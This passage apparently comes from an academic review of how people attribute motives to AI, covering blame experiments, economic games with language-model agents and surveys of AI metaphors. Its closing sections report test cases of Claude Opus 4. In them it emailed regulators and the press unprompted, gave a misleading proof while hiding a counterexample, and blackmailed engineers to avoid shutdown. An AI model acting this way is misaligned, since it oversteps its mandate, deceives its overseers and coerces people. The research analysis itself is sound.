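| AI | 3.03 | 2.36 | 10.2 | 5.8 |
| Programmer | 6.13 | 5.78 | 25.4 | 22.5 |
| Company | 6.04 | 5.63 | 23.2 | 29.5 |
| Government | 5.23 | 5.02 | 11.1 | 11.2 |
| AI management team | – | – | 30.1 | 31.0 |

When participants had to divide a fixed total of blame, they gave the AI more and the company less if the AI was human-like. When they could give each party as much blame as they liked, they still blamed the human-like AI more, but the company's rating was slightly higher too, though not significantly. The fixed total may have produced the apparent shift, because any blame added to the AI's share had to come from somebody else's. The evidence for the shift in the third study is also weak. Joo used one-sided tests, and neither the AI's gain nor the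 company's loss would have been significant at the usual level on a two-sided test.

So seeing a mind in an AI seems to lead people to blame it without excusing the others involved. This is a problem for the view that people must choose between blaming the model and blaming its owner. But even when the AI had a name and a hobby, people gave about 90 per cent of the responsibility to humans. That fits the idea that people look through the AI to the company behind it, although they can blame a company for carelessness without thinking it had a bad motive. The evidence is also limited because Joo collected the answers in early 2022, before ChatGPT came out, using short stories about systems that could not explain themselves.

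### A depiction of someone with motives

The second account explains how a person can talk seriously about a machine's wishes without believing in them. In *Social Robots as Depictions of Social Agents*, Clark and Fischer (2023) ask why people who know that a robot is a mechanical device still greet it, answer it and apologise to it. They propose that people treat the robot as a depiction of a social agent, much as they treat a ventriloquist's dummy.

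People easily distinguish three things in a depiction. With a hand puppet, these are the green cloth, the cloth seen as a depiction of a crocodile, and the crocodile in the story, which wants to eat the policeman. A child can shout a warning to the policeman while knowing that the cloth can't eat him. With a robot, the machinery takes the place of the cloth, and people use it as a guide to imagine a character and pretend to talk to it. This pretence is not a mistake, and people can stop pretending whenever they like.

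Clark and Fischer include virtual assistants among their examples, so the account extends naturally to chatbots. The words on the screen are the cloth, and the character is the helpful assistant who "wants to make sure you saw this". One user quoted in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) said that a chatbot's memory made it feel "like a person, but also a robot", which is roughly how someone might describe a good puppet. (Whether the model itself is playing a role is a separate question.)

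This account is compatible with the view that people look through the model to the company behind it, because Clark and Fischer also hold that people recognise the designers who make a robot and the clients who use it. The same user could therefore say that the assistant wants to help her, meaning the character, and that the company wants her money.

#### Replies to the depiction account

The journal published the paper with replies from other researchers. Eng, Yam and Gray answered that people who are face to face with something that moves and talks treat it as a real social agent with a mind, not as a picture of one. A person would greet a robot on either view, so people's friendliness to robots can't settle the matter.

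Malle and Zhao distinguished the claim that robots are only depictions from the claim that people think of them as depictions. The first could be true and the second false if people don't notice that a robot is a depiction. Only the second claim bears on how people attribute motives.

Franklin, Awad and colleagues objected that people do hold robots responsible in some circumstances, particularly when a robot does something that neither its user nor its programmer could have predicted. This objection is stronger for language models, because developers usually can't predict what a model will write in a particular conversation, as a puppeteer can predict what a puppet will do. A model's actions can also have real consequences, unlike those of a character in a story. If a model emails the compliance department and names an employee, he may lose his job. He probably wouldn't regard the email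 as make-believe, though he might ask who had set the model up to send it.

### Social habits without belief or pretence

Nass and Moon, whose experiments found people being polite to computers, rejected belief as an explanation but did not propose pretence instead. They thought people respond to a few cues, such as language and turn-taking, by following habits learned with other people, without considering what they are dealing with. According to *On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* (Lee and Hahn, 2024), people in this research responded socially even when they acknowledged that computers are not human.

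Mindlessness and pretence are close to opposites. Someone who plays along with a crocodile puppet is thinking of both the cloth and the crocodile, while someone who thanks a cash machine is hardly thinking about the machine.

In *Source Orientation in Human-Computer Interaction* (2000), Sundar and Nass tested whether people who are social towards computers are really thinking of the programmer behind them. They told some participants that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with a programmer, although the program was the same. The two groups responded differently, so the computer group apparently was not already thinking of a programmer. But those computers had no advertisers behind them, and users of a free chatbot have more reason to think about who is paying for it.

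### Telling belief from pretence

A survey question such as "Does this chatbot have intentions?" is an explicit measure because people know what the researchers are asking about and can consider their answer. With an implicit measure, researchers infer the attribution from something else, such as how people explain an act when nobody has asked them about minds. Someone who believes in a chatbot's motives should show it on both kinds of measure. When people deny that a chatbot has a mind but explain its behaviour by what it wanted, they may be pretending, for example, or they may have slipped into a habit that they would disown if they thought about it.

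Lee and Hahn had 137 Koreans discuss a stressful event with Allen, a chatbot that followed a script. The participants then rated how far they had felt that Allen could think, act, and feel pain and fear. The average was 2.9 on a scale from 1 to 7. Next, they saw a cartoon in which Allen received a present other than the one it had wanted, but told the giver that it liked the present. Although the average rating was low, 83 of the 137 gave a reason that involved a mental state when asked why Allen had said this, for instance that it did not want to hurt the giver's feelings. The others gave explanations such as the chatbot's algorithm.

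More than half the participants attributed a thought, feeling or motive to a chatbot that, on average, they did not credit with much of a mind. But the cartoon depicted the chatbot as wanting a different present, so participants may have been explaining the behaviour of a cartoon character, as they might explain why a bear in a picture book is sad. Clark and Fischer would expect this, so the study can't show that people unconsciously believed Allen had a mind.

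The implicit measure did predict some ratings of the real conversation. When Allen had offered sympathy and encouragement, participants who gave mental explanations rated its messages as more effective than the rest (4.5 against 3.2 out of 7). When it had only asked questions, the ratings were nearly the same (4.5 against 4.6). Perhaps sympathy works only on people who see someone behind it. But the participants who gave mental explanations may also have been more willing to pretend, as an audience must be to enjoy a puppet show.

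To separate the explanations, researchers would have to ask more than one question about the same act. They could ask why the chatbot did it, then whether the chatbot itself really wanted that, and then give people time to think or some reason to be accurate. The results should look something like this:

| | Why did it do that? | Did it really want that? | After time to think |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Names a motive | Yes | Little changes |
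| Pretence | Names the character's motive | No | Still names it for the character, but not for the model |
| Habit | May name a motive | Perhaps a hasty yes | Takes it back |

Lee and Hahn asked the first question about a cartoon character, and their ratings of thinking and feeling correspond only roughly to the second question.

### What each account predicts

Changing a model's owner while keeping its words the same is the obvious way to test whether people attribute its apparent motives to the owner. Suppose a chatbot advises a woman to change her electricity tariff. Some participants read that a consumer charity runs the chatbot, and others that the electricity company does. If people ascribe the owner's motive, they should see a wish to help in the first case and self-interest in the second.

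The test needs some care, because people would also suspect a human adviser more if the electricity company employed him. In the experiments by Bigman and colleagues, people saw more prejudice in an algorithm when it came from a company known for treating women badly. This fits the view that people look through the algorithm to the company, but it also fits the ordinary suspicion they would have of the company's staff. A better test would have the charity sell the chatbot to the electricity company without changing the software. A human adviser who changes employers takes some of his own motives with him, so people who read models as they read people should still give the chatbot some credit for wanting to help, while people who look through it to its owner should change their minds completely.

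The chatbot could also act against its owner's interests, for example by telling the customer that a rival company is cheaper. Someone who sees the chatbot as a person can say that it wanted to help her. Someone who thinks an AI just applies its rules can say that it compared the prices as it was built to do. But someone who attributes the chatbot's motives to the company has to explain why the company would want this, perhaps to win her trust for a later sale, or conclude that something has gone wrong.

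If people treat models as depictions, they should readily see spite in one. Suppose the same model plays a kind nurse in one game and a vindictive landlord in another. People should say that the landlord wants to ruin his tenant, but deny that the model bears anyone a grudge. The view that people consider malice unlikely in an AI doesn't obviously explain why they would see it so readily in the landlord. People also shouldn't expect the spite to carry over when the model stops playing the landlord and helps with a tax return, just as they don't distrust an actor because he played a poisoner, though they are wary of a colleague they have watched take revenge.

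If politeness toward chatbots is a habit triggered by conversational cues, people should be more polite to a chatbot that talks in the first person than to one that prints the same advice as a list, regardless of who owns it or what motives they think it has. A user might even thank a chatbot for its help a minute after accusing it of working for advertisers.

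## How people act when a model's motives affect them

Games with money at stake are a useful check on what people say about models. People lose nothing by carelessly answering a survey about a chatbot's intentions, but a bad guess costs them money when they have to decide how much of their own to entrust to it. Someone may deny in a survey that a model has intentions and still refuse to trust it with ten pounds.

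Games also have a weakness. A player can often do well just by predicting what her partner will do, without attributing a motive to it, just as someone can expect a broken vending machine to keep the coin. For each result, we have to ask whether players needed to judge why their partner acted or only to predict what it would do.

### Three games

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. One version pays these points:

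| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 70 each | 10 for the player, 80 for the partner |
| Player defects | 80 for the player, 10 for the partner | 40 each |

Defecting earns a player 10 points more if the partner cooperates and 30 more if the partner defects, so this version has the same conflict as the five-person one described earlier.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer might offer a responder £2 out of £10. If the responder accepts, the proposer keeps the other £8. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. People tend to refuse offers below about 30 per cent of the total, according to *Ambient Lights Influence Perception and Decision-Making*.

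In the trust game, the first player has £10 and can send any part of it to the second player. The experimenter triples whatever she sends. If she sends it all, the second player has £30. He can return half, which leaves each of them with £15, or keep everything and leave her with nothing.

Players in the prisoner's dilemma, and the first player in the trust game, have to act before they know what their partner will do, so their forecast matters a great deal. The responder in the ultimatum game already knows the offer, so if she plays only once, she has nothing to forecast. If she accepts £2 from one source but refuses it from another, she must care about something besides the money.

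### The same offer from a person and from chance

*When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair* (Blount, 1995) compared offers made by a chance device with offers made by a person who stood to gain by offering little. People accepted lower offers from the chance device. Someone who cared only about their own money, or only about how equal the shares were, would have treated the two alike. The experiment became the classic evidence that people respond to the motive behind an offer as well as to its size.

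People also respond to the outcome itself. *Fairness overrides reputation* describes an experiment, using Blount's method, in which the responder knew that a random mechanism would pick one of two possible divisions. The researchers expected people to refuse an 8/2 split most often when the alternative was 5/5, even though no one had chosen to be unfair. But they expected the alternative to matter less than it would if a person had deliberately passed over the even split.

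Proposers seem to know that responders look for intentions. Inaba, Inoue and colleagues (2018), in *Preference and strategy in proposer's prosocial giving in the ultimatum game*, made it unclear to the responder whether the proposer had intended the offer, and told the proposer so. Proposers then made more unfair offers than in the ordinary game. (A company that leaves its offers to a model is in a similar position.)

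People who see no motive in a model should respond to a low offer from it much as they would to one from a chance device, while people who read it as a person should see the offer as greedy. In the ultimatum game described earlier, people were more willing to accept a low offer from an AI than from another participant. Blount's result would suggest this if people see less motive in an AI than in a person. But the experiment had no chance device, so we can't tell how similarly participants would have treated the two.

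### The machine penalty

People usually cooperate less with machines than with other people, a difference that researchers call the machine penalty. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example that human drivers are more likely to deny the right of way to a self-driving car than to another human driver. To do this, a driver only needs to expect that the car will brake, though she might also think that it can't be offended.

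The same two considerations, what the partner will do and whether its losses matter, apply in the prisoner's dilemma. Let w again be how much a player values her partner's points relative to her own. If she is certain that her partner will cooperate, she should cooperate when w is above about 0.17, because 70 + 70w is then more than 80 + 10w. If she thinks her partner is equally likely to cooperate or defect, w has to exceed 0.4, and if she is certain of defection, it has to exceed 0.75. Expecting cooperation therefore lowers the w she needs to cooperate, but a player who doesn't value her partner's points at all will defect whatever she expects. The machine penalty could arise because people expect machines to cooperate less or because they don't care what machines win, and neither requires any view about a machine's motives.

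Incentives can get people to cooperate with machines as much as with humans. In *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues had nearly 2,000 people play a repeated public goods game, in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pool. When players could only reward or only punish one another, they cooperated more with partners they assumed to be machines, but still less than with partners they assumed to be human; when they could do both, the gap closed. People's beliefs about machines as partners evidently don't stop them from cooperating when the rules make it worthwhile.

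### Fair, selfish and altruistic agents

Wang and colleagues went further and gave language models different motives. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities, 144 for each of eight groups, to play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs above, each round with a new partner. In each round, both players sent two short messages, made their choices and saw the result. In one group the partners were other students, and in three groups they were agents running on GPT-4, an OpenAI model that was a year old when the experiment took place in spring 2024. The other four groups repeated this design, but the researchers told the students only that their partners might be humans or machines.

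The agents differed only in a short description of who they were. The selfish agent's only motivation was to maximise its own payoff. The altruistic agent, which the researchers call cooperative, was to maximise both its own payoff and its partner's, and to care about its partner's feelings. The fair agent valued fairness and its partner's interests but gave its own interests somewhat more weight.

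The students never saw these descriptions and could infer little from the messages, because all three kinds of agent more than 99 per cent of the time said they would cooperate. But the altruistic agents almost always cooperated, the fair ones usually did, and the selfish ones mostly defected.

An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Overcome the Machine Penalty When Acting Fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024), reports how much less people cooperated with each agent than other students did with one another:

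| Partner | Students knew it was a machine | Students knew only that it might be |
|---|---|---|
| Fair agent | 3.8 percentage points less | 2.2 less |
| Altruistic agent | 16.9 less | 6.3 less |
| Selfish agent | 26.5 less | 12.5 less |

Neither difference for the fair agent was statistically significant. When the students knew that their partner was a machine, the differences for the selfish and altruistic agents were both significant. When they didn't know, the difference for the selfish agent was still significant, but the difference for the altruistic agent was significant in only one of the researchers' two tests.

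#### What the students expected

After the ten rounds, the students guessed how many of the other participants had cooperated, with a bonus of 10 yuan for a correct answer. Those who had played with fair agents gave the highest estimates, higher even than those who had played with humans. Those who had played with selfish agents mostly expected defection. Those who had played with altruistic agents were split on whether others would return the generosity or exploit it. The researchers didn't ask students to predict their own partner's choice, which they list as a limitation of the study.

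Whether a student cooperated was more closely related to these guesses than to any opinion about the partner. Wang and colleagues take the guesses as a sign that the fair agents had made cooperation seem normal. But cooperating for ten rounds may itself have led students to assume that most people would cooperate.

#### Why altruism did not win cooperation

The students also rated their partners from −3 to 3 on several traits. These are the averages when they knew whether the partner was human:

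| Partner | Trustworthy | Fair | Intelligent | Agency | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | −0.59 | −0.60 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.93 |
| Fair agent | 1.45 | 1.38 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.14 |
| Altruistic agent | 2.42 | 1.96 | −0.10 | 1.35 | −0.13 |
| Selfish agent | −1.42 | −1.01 | 0.61 | −0.25 | 0.08 |

The students considered the altruistic agents by far the most trustworthy partners, but cooperated with them less than with fellow students, whom on average they did not consider trustworthy at all. They understood the agents and took advantage of them. Doing so could earn a student an extra 10 points a round, worth 0.6 yuan, or 6 yuan over the whole game. The average student earned 63 yuan.

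Predictions of what the partner will do can't explain this, since a partner who is certain to cooperate is the easiest to cooperate with. The player then needs a w of only 0.17. So the students must have cared less about what the altruistic agents got than about what other students got. Their ratings of experience, the ability to feel, suggest that they may have thought nobody would be worse off if the agent lost. The pattern is not new. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024), another version of the same study, cites a 2021 paper subtitled "Humans are keen to exploit benevolent AI".

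However, students gave fair agents almost the same low ratings for experience and still cooperated with them. Wang and colleagues suggest that people respond to strong reciprocity, which means cooperating with others but stopping if they don't cooperate in return. The fair agents behaved somewhat like this. When the researchers had the agents play one another, fair agents cooperated 99.7 per cent of the time with other fair agents and 77.4 per cent with selfish ones, while altruistic agents still cooperated with selfish ones 95.8 per cent of the time. A student might feel bound by an agreement if her partner would hold her to it, but not if her partner would cooperate regardless. If so, the students saw something like a sense of fairness in the agent, which would be a motive in a fuller sense than forecasting its behaviour requires.

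But the experiment may not show that people prefer fair agents to altruistic ones, because the researchers ran each group in a single city. Among the students who knew what they were playing with, those with human, altruistic and selfish partners were all in Kunming, and those with fair agents were in Xi'an. The Xi'an group also had a higher proportion of women (about 68 per cent, against 48 per cent in the group with human partners). The repetition with unlabelled partners has the same problem, because the students with altruistic agents were in Taiyuan and those with fair agents were again in Xi'an. The low cooperation with altruistic agents and the result for unlabelled fair agents look more secure, because in each case the matching group with human partners was in the same city.

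The study also didn't include a human who always cooperated. The altruistic agents did worse than ordinary students, who often broke their promises, but people might exploit a stranger who was always generous just as readily. Without that comparison, we can't say that the students treated the agents' generosity differently from a person's. We can conclude even less from how they treated the selfish agents, because anyone would become less willing to cooperate after being cheated for a few rounds, whatever they thought the reason was.

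### What people expect of a clever opponent

In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) studied expectations more directly. In their game, three players each choose a whole number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins £3. Players who tie share the prize. If a player expects the other two to average 50, she should choose about 29, which is two-thirds of the average of 29, 50 and 50. But if the others reason the same way, they will also choose lower numbers, so she should go lower still. If all three kept reasoning this way, they would choose zero.

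The researchers had 72 students play against two other students, and later against ChatGPT and Claude, which the instructions described as advanced. The average choice was 29 against students and 23 against the models. Expecting the other two players to average 40 instead of 50 would lower a player's choice by roughly the same amount. Most of the drop came from an increase in the number of students choosing zero, from three to eleven.

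Learning during the experiment may explain the difference, because people always played against humans first. In three of the four sessions, they had played several other versions of the game before the relevant round against humans. In those sessions, the average difference was only 4.1 and no longer statistically significant, and the evidence for the increase in zeros was also weaker.

When asked why, six of the eleven people who chose zero against the models said the models could work out the answer. This reason assumes little about the models' motives beyond that they were trying to win. The rules set that goal, just as the rules of chess set the goal of Dennett's computer. People also adjust for the ability of human opponents. Barak and Costa-Gomes cite an earlier experiment in which players chose lower numbers against graduate students than against undergraduates. So these six people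 treated the models much as they would treat clever humans, at least in judging their ability.

More surprisingly, four others expected the models to choose zero in order to cooperate, so that everyone would share the prize. The eleventh expected the models to cooperate at least with each other. These explanations come close to giving the models a prosocial motive, although nothing in the game encourages cooperation. Three players who share the prize get £1 each, which is what each could expect on average anyway, and they could share it by all choosing the same number, whatever it was. These people must therefore have already had the idea that models are cooperative. But they were only five of 72 people, and the researchers report reasons only for those who chose zero.

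The players who chose zero were wrong about the models. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had both picked 50 when the researchers gave them the problem beforehand. Any number below 50 would have beaten them, so players lost nothing by overestimating them. People who have used the far more capable successors to these models may well have different expectations now.

### Giving to a machine that feels and trusting one that plans

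People's indifference to what a machine gets may depend on whether they think it can feel. In *Perception of experience influences altruism and perception of agency influences trust*, Oudah, Makovi and colleagues (2024) tested this with robots. They used the trust game and a dictator game, in which one player decides how much money to give the other, who can only accept it.

The researchers first showed 730 people robots whose appearance ranged from mechanical to human. People gave more in the dictator game to robots they thought had more experience, the ability to feel, and sent more in the trust game to robots they thought had more agency, the ability to plan and act. But the robots also differed in other ways, such as attractiveness. So the researchers asked another 150 people to play with a robot whose picture stayed the same while its description changed. They described it as able or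 unable to feel pain, and as able or unable to plan its actions and control itself.

People gave more to a robot described as able to feel pain, whether or not it could plan, and they trusted a robot more if it was described as able to plan, whether or not it could feel. The first result has nothing to do with the robot's motives, since the receiver in a dictator game takes no action that a motive would explain. But it supports the explanation that the students exploited the altruistic agents because they thought nobody would feel the loss.

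Trust is more revealing, because a robot that can plan and control itself is better able to repay a player but also better able to cheat her. If people thought such a robot was selfish, its abilities would give them no reason to send it more money, so they must have assumed it would use those abilities to pay them back. We would expect this if people consider self-interest unlikely in a machine. The wording may have encouraged the assumption, since "self-control" suggests someone who resists temptation. People may also have doubted that a robot that can't plan its actions could return anything, which would be a judgment about its abilities rather than its motives.

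People sent more than half of their money to all but one of the robot images, which Oudah and colleagues say is more than people usually send to other humans. They attribute this to betrayal aversion, which means that people dislike losing money more when someone has betrayed them. A machine can fail to pay, but if it has no motive, it can't betray anyone. This is one of the clearer signs in these games that people see less motive in a machine than in a person. However, the figure for humans comes from other experiments, and these participants were dealing with pictures of robots that wrote nothing to them.

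### Changing the motive and nothing else

In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, the selfish agent also defected far more often than the altruistic one, so the students could have responded to its behaviour without thinking about its motive. Oudah and colleagues ruled out the robot's behaviour as an explanation, but they varied its abilities rather than its motives. To find out whether people care about a model's motives, researchers would have to change the apparent motive and keep the model's behaviour the same.

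Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment on political chatbots comes fairly close to testing how people act when a model's motives affect them, since the participants who were less persuaded after reading the chatbot's instructions were reacting to its purpose and not just to its arguments. But they had no money at stake, and the campaign behind the chatbot had the same purpose.

An ultimatum game could test whether people respond to a model's motives themselves or only use them to predict what it will do. Every responder would get the same offer of £2 out of £10 from the same model. Some would read that the model was instructed to keep as much as possible, and others that it was instructed to offer everyone a fifth. Since responders play once and already know the offer, they would have nothing left to predict, so prediction couldn't explain a difference in refusals. Researchers could also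 vary whether the £8 goes to the company that runs the model or to nobody. People who attribute the greed to the company should refuse mainly when it would profit, while people who attribute it to the model should refuse even when nobody would get the £8.

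## Whether the four motives fit what people say about language models

No published study appears to have asked people to rate an AI on the twelve statements about Dr Bauer. Researchers have had language models rate Dr Bauer, but that doesn't show how people judge AI. The nearest evidence is what people say about AI in their own words and a few surveys of whether they expect it to be hostile or good.

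### What people compare AI to

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, collected 11,790 metaphors for AI from a representative sample of Americans between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like ..." and gave a reason. The researchers grouped the answers by meaning, partly by computer and partly by hand, and arrived at twenty groups that covered about 90 per cent of them. No group corresponds to a motive, but some of the comparisons suggest one more than others do. A rough sorting looks like this:

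| What the comparison suggests | Groups | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| A thing with no ends of its own | Tool, search engine, computer, library, mirror | 35% |
| Someone who helps | Assistant, teacher, friend | 13% |
| Someone who takes from others | Thief | 0.5% |
| Unclear | Brain, robot, child, genie, god and six others | 41% |

Comparisons to helpers come closest to fitting one of the four motives, the prosocial one. But people employ assistants to do what they ask, and one participant compared AI to an assistant because you can delegate tasks to it, which leaves open whether it cares about the person delegating them. A genie can also grant wishes without liking the person who makes them. Even the comparison to a thief is ambiguous, since one participant wrote that AI passes off other people's work as original and was "created to steal jobs", which attributes at least part of the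 motive to whoever created it.

None of the twenty groups suggests duty. This is weak evidence that people don't see a sense of duty in AI, because they were asked how AI works, not what it wants. The answers also stop nine months before the reports about Claude described below.

Over the period, people compared AI more often to a teacher, a friend or an assistant, and less often to a computer, a search engine or a mirror. Cheng and colleagues also had a computer score each metaphor for warmth, and the average rose by 41 per cent. This score is not a good measure of perceived helpfulness, though, since "Shoddy thief" was among the answers that scored as warm.

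Surveys with fixed questions provide even less evidence about motives. In *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?*, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) surveyed 3,500 US adults in 2021 and 2023 and found that people felt more threatened by AI in 2023. They treat feeling threatened as a sign that people see AI as a harmful moral agent. But people also feel threatened by floods, which have no motives, and by careless drivers, who mean no harm. In the same surveys, 69 per cent supported a ban on sentient AI and 71 per cent agreed that sentient AI would deserve respect, so people can evidently want to ban it without thinking ill of it.

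### Expecting AI to be hostile or good

Some people imagine an AI with hostile aims. *Suspicious of AI?* (2025) reports four studies, with 1,897 people in total, on the belief that the authorities will use AI to oppress humanity or that AI will do so itself. In two experiments, people were more inclined to hold such beliefs when the researchers described AI as more autonomous and less interdependent with humans. In most cases, the perceived threat to society helped explain the effect. A further study in the United States and China replicated one of these experiments, although people in the two countries held the beliefs to different extents.

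The first belief attributes the motive to people in power and the second to AI, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean that someone thinks AI is malicious. Oppression also fits two of the four motives, since an oppressor may want power or want the victims to suffer. The experiments do suggest that people find sinister purposes more believable in an AI that acts on its own. If so, experiments on a chatbot that only answers questions may underestimate how readily people would suspect an agent that sends emails.

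People also expect some moral motivation from AI. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) ran nine studies with 3,895 people to test whether people think a more intelligent AI would be more moral. According to the orthogonality thesis, from AI safety research, a more intelligent AI need not be more moral, because an agent can pursue almost any goal intelligently.

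In one of the pilot studies, participants read about OmegaAI, which was comparable to ChatGPT, and rated its morality at 3.22 on a scale from 1 to 7. After reading that a breakthrough had made it super-intelligent, they rated it at 3.46. They considered it less moral than the average human both times.

A smarter AI might only understand moral rules better, as a clever psychopath does, so in later experiments Myers and Everett asked separately about moral understanding and moral motivation. For motivation, they asked whether the agent was concerned with avoiding harm, was motivated to help others, and cared about fairness. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent had. People still expected more moral motivation from a more intelligent agent. Reading about a sudden increase in intelligence raised the moral motivation they expected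 about twice as much for OmegaAI as for a man called Tom (standardised increases of 1.07 and 0.56).

So people can readily imagine an AI that wants to help or be fair, although they saw more of this motivation in humans in the experiment that compared agents of high and low intelligence. The results don't show whether people would separate helping from duty in an AI, because the researchers averaged the three answers into one score. Participants also judged what OmegaAI was like rather than explaining something it did, which is closer to judging a trait than a motive.

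### Claude Opus 4 and the falsified drug trial

In May 2025, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published an account of a language model acting much as Dr Bauer did. The account is in the system card for Claude Opus 4, a document about the model's behaviour in tests.

While working as an assistant in a simulated pharmaceutical company, the model came across evidence of fraud in a drug trial. Executives planned to report 87 serious adverse events instead of 142 and to destroy the original data. A simulated user had asked only a simple, loosely related question. Before the user could intervene, the model emailed two US government health agencies and copied the financial regulator's whistleblowing address and ProPublica, a news organisation.

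The email warned that thousands of patients could suffer preventable heart attacks, strokes or liver failure, and accused the company of putting $3.2 billion in revenue before their lives. Taken at face value, it expresses a prosocial motive and attributes an individualistic one to the executives. But the model's instructions told it to act boldly in service of values such as integrity and public welfare, and to follow its conscience even if this conflicted with routine procedures. An observer who knows this could instead explain the email as the model following its instructions.

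VentureBeat, a technology news site, quoted reactions on the social network X after Sam Bowman, a researcher at Anthropic, posted about the behaviour. The table also includes VentureBeat's own explanation and a comment by the programmer Simon Willison.

| Who | What they said | Explanation | Nearest of the four motives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman | It acts if it "thinks you're doing something egregiously immoral" | The model's moral judgment | Deontic |
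| Co-founder of Nous Research, an AI group | Models commonly mistake harmless recipes for dangerous ones | Error | None |
| A developer | "Nobody likes a rat"; blames "pretty idealistic people" | Disloyalty in the model, idealism in its makers | Deontic or prosocial, but in the makers |
| Ben Hyak, founder of an AI monitoring firm | It calls the police if it "detects you doing something illegal" | A trigger | None |
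| Austin Allred, founder of a coding school | Asks Anthropic's team whether they have lost their minds | The makers' bad judgment | None |
| VentureBeat | Anthropic trained its models to "assiduously avoid wrongdoing" | Training | Deontic, but stated as a cause |
| Willison | It will "snitch on you if you tell it to 'take initiative'" and then behave atrociously | Following instructions | None |

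Nobody in the table says that the model wanted to protect patients, gain something or ruin the executives. Duty is the only one of the four motives that comes close to how they saw the model itself, and even Bowman's wording only implies it. People call anyone who informs on others a rat or a snitch, including a colleague who did it from conscience, so using these words for the model doesn't necessarily accuse it of malice.

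The rest is mostly about instructions, training, mistakes and the people at Anthropic. This fits the design stance and the view that people attribute what a model does to the company that made it. VentureBeat first described the behaviour as a feature, which implies that someone intended it, but later corrected this.

These reactions are a poor sample, however. A reporter chose them for a story about a backlash, and they came from developers and heavy users of AI. Most of these people were worried about what the model might do to them, and nobody had asked them why it sent the email. An employee who hears that the firm has hired an informer may likewise complain about the management before wondering about the informer's motives.

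People's explanations also depended on what information they had. Bowman's original post, as VentureBeat quotes it, didn't mention the instruction to act boldly, so people replying to it could hardly offer that as an explanation. Willison offered that explanation after quoting the part of the system card that mentions such instructions. Bowman later rewrote his post to say that the behaviour required unusual instructions and free access to tools.

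Anthropic explained the email as part of a broader tendency to take initiative, which also led the model to tidy up whole sections of code when asked for one small change. Among 414 test conversations, an automatic search found 58 surprising, high-impact actions by Claude Opus 4 that nobody had directly asked for, compared with 36 by Claude Sonnet 4, a model released alongside it. Initiative is a trait, not a motive, since a person can show it for any of the four motives. When Anthropic scored the conversations, it used the word "motives" only for self-preservation, but it scored whistleblowing only by whether the model attempted it.

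### Four explanations that may not fit

People who test language models use different categories of behaviour from psychologists who study whistleblowers. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports on tests for sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily), whistleblowing, self-preservation and helping people to misuse a model. Some of these are only kinds of behaviour, but others suggest goals that an observer might ascribe to a model, whether or not the model has them.

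#### Following instructions

The questionnaire's deontic statements are about moral obligations, moral values and doing the right thing, so "It was only doing what it was told" isn't necessarily a deontic explanation. An employee who follows an order to shred documents needn't think it right. He may obey because he believes he owes it to his employer, because he wants to keep his job, or because he trusts that the order will help someone. For him, obedience is usually a goal that serves one of the four motives.

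With a model, an observer may have nothing further in mind. Anthropic (2026) draws a similar distinction in later tests of models from six companies, separating harmful compliance, in which a model carries out a user's harmful request, from cases in which the model pursues its own motivations.

The Claude case can't show which explanation is better, because the instructions told the model to follow its conscience, so obedience and duty would both have led it to send the email. An observer could separate the two by imagining that the instructions had told it to leave ethical matters to the staff. She sees obedience if she thinks it would then have kept quiet, and duty if she thinks it would still have reported the fraud. Since the twelve statements don't distinguish these motives, obedience needs its own category. The list may well need that category for humans too.

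#### Pleasing the user

A man who praises a friend's terrible novel may want to make her happy, which is a prosocial motive, or may want her to like him, which is an individualistic one. People could read either motive into a chatbot that praises the novel. An observer who thinks the chatbot is being kind should expect it to tell her an unwelcome truth when her health is at stake, while one who thinks it wants approval should expect it to keep flattering her.

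This explanation therefore doesn't require a new category, but it leaves open who benefits from the flattery. The answer might be the company, if people think that flattered customers keep paying. Pleasing the user also can't explain the email about the drug trial, because the model acted without consulting the user and accused the company it was working for.

#### Raising a score

The system card describes a case from training in which an observer might well suspect that the model was after a score. It had to prove that for all real numbers x, y and z

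6(xy + yz + zx) ≤ (x + y + z)(x + y + z + √(3(x² + y² + z²)))

The statement is false. If x, y and z are all −1, the left side is 18 and the right side is 0. The model found this counterexample in its reasoning, but then answered with a plausible-looking proof that didn't mention it. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly noted that the user had asked for a proof, so an observer could equally well say that it was following instructions or trying to please.

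A student who hands in a fake proof for a better mark is acting from self-interest, because the mark will help him get a degree and then a job. If a model wants a high score, the score may not lead to anything an observer would call a benefit. The observer might agree that the model "wanted to gain an advantage" but disagree that it "wanted to benefit itself", although both statements are supposed to measure the individualistic motive. The questionnaire should therefore start out with separate statements about score-seeking. If people's answers to these rise and fall with their answers to the individualistic statements, score-seeking doesn't need its own category.

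#### Staying in operation

The same system card led to a second set of headlines. In a fictional test scenario, Claude Opus 4 often blackmailed engineers when there were signs that they would switch it off, threatening to expose their secrets. Nolan (2025), in *Anthropic’s new AI model threatened to reveal engineer’s affair*, wrote that it did this "to avoid being shut down". She attributed a goal to the model, as a reporter would to a human blackmailer. The Decoder, another news site, wrote that the model sometimes "started showing a mind of its own" in such tests.

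Of the four explanations, this one fits the existing categories best. Someone who commits blackmail to save his own life is acting for himself. The threat would harm the engineer, but only as a means, so it needn't suggest a competitive motive. (Participants might still agree that the model "wanted to harm others", because the statement doesn't distinguish harm as a means from harm as an end.)

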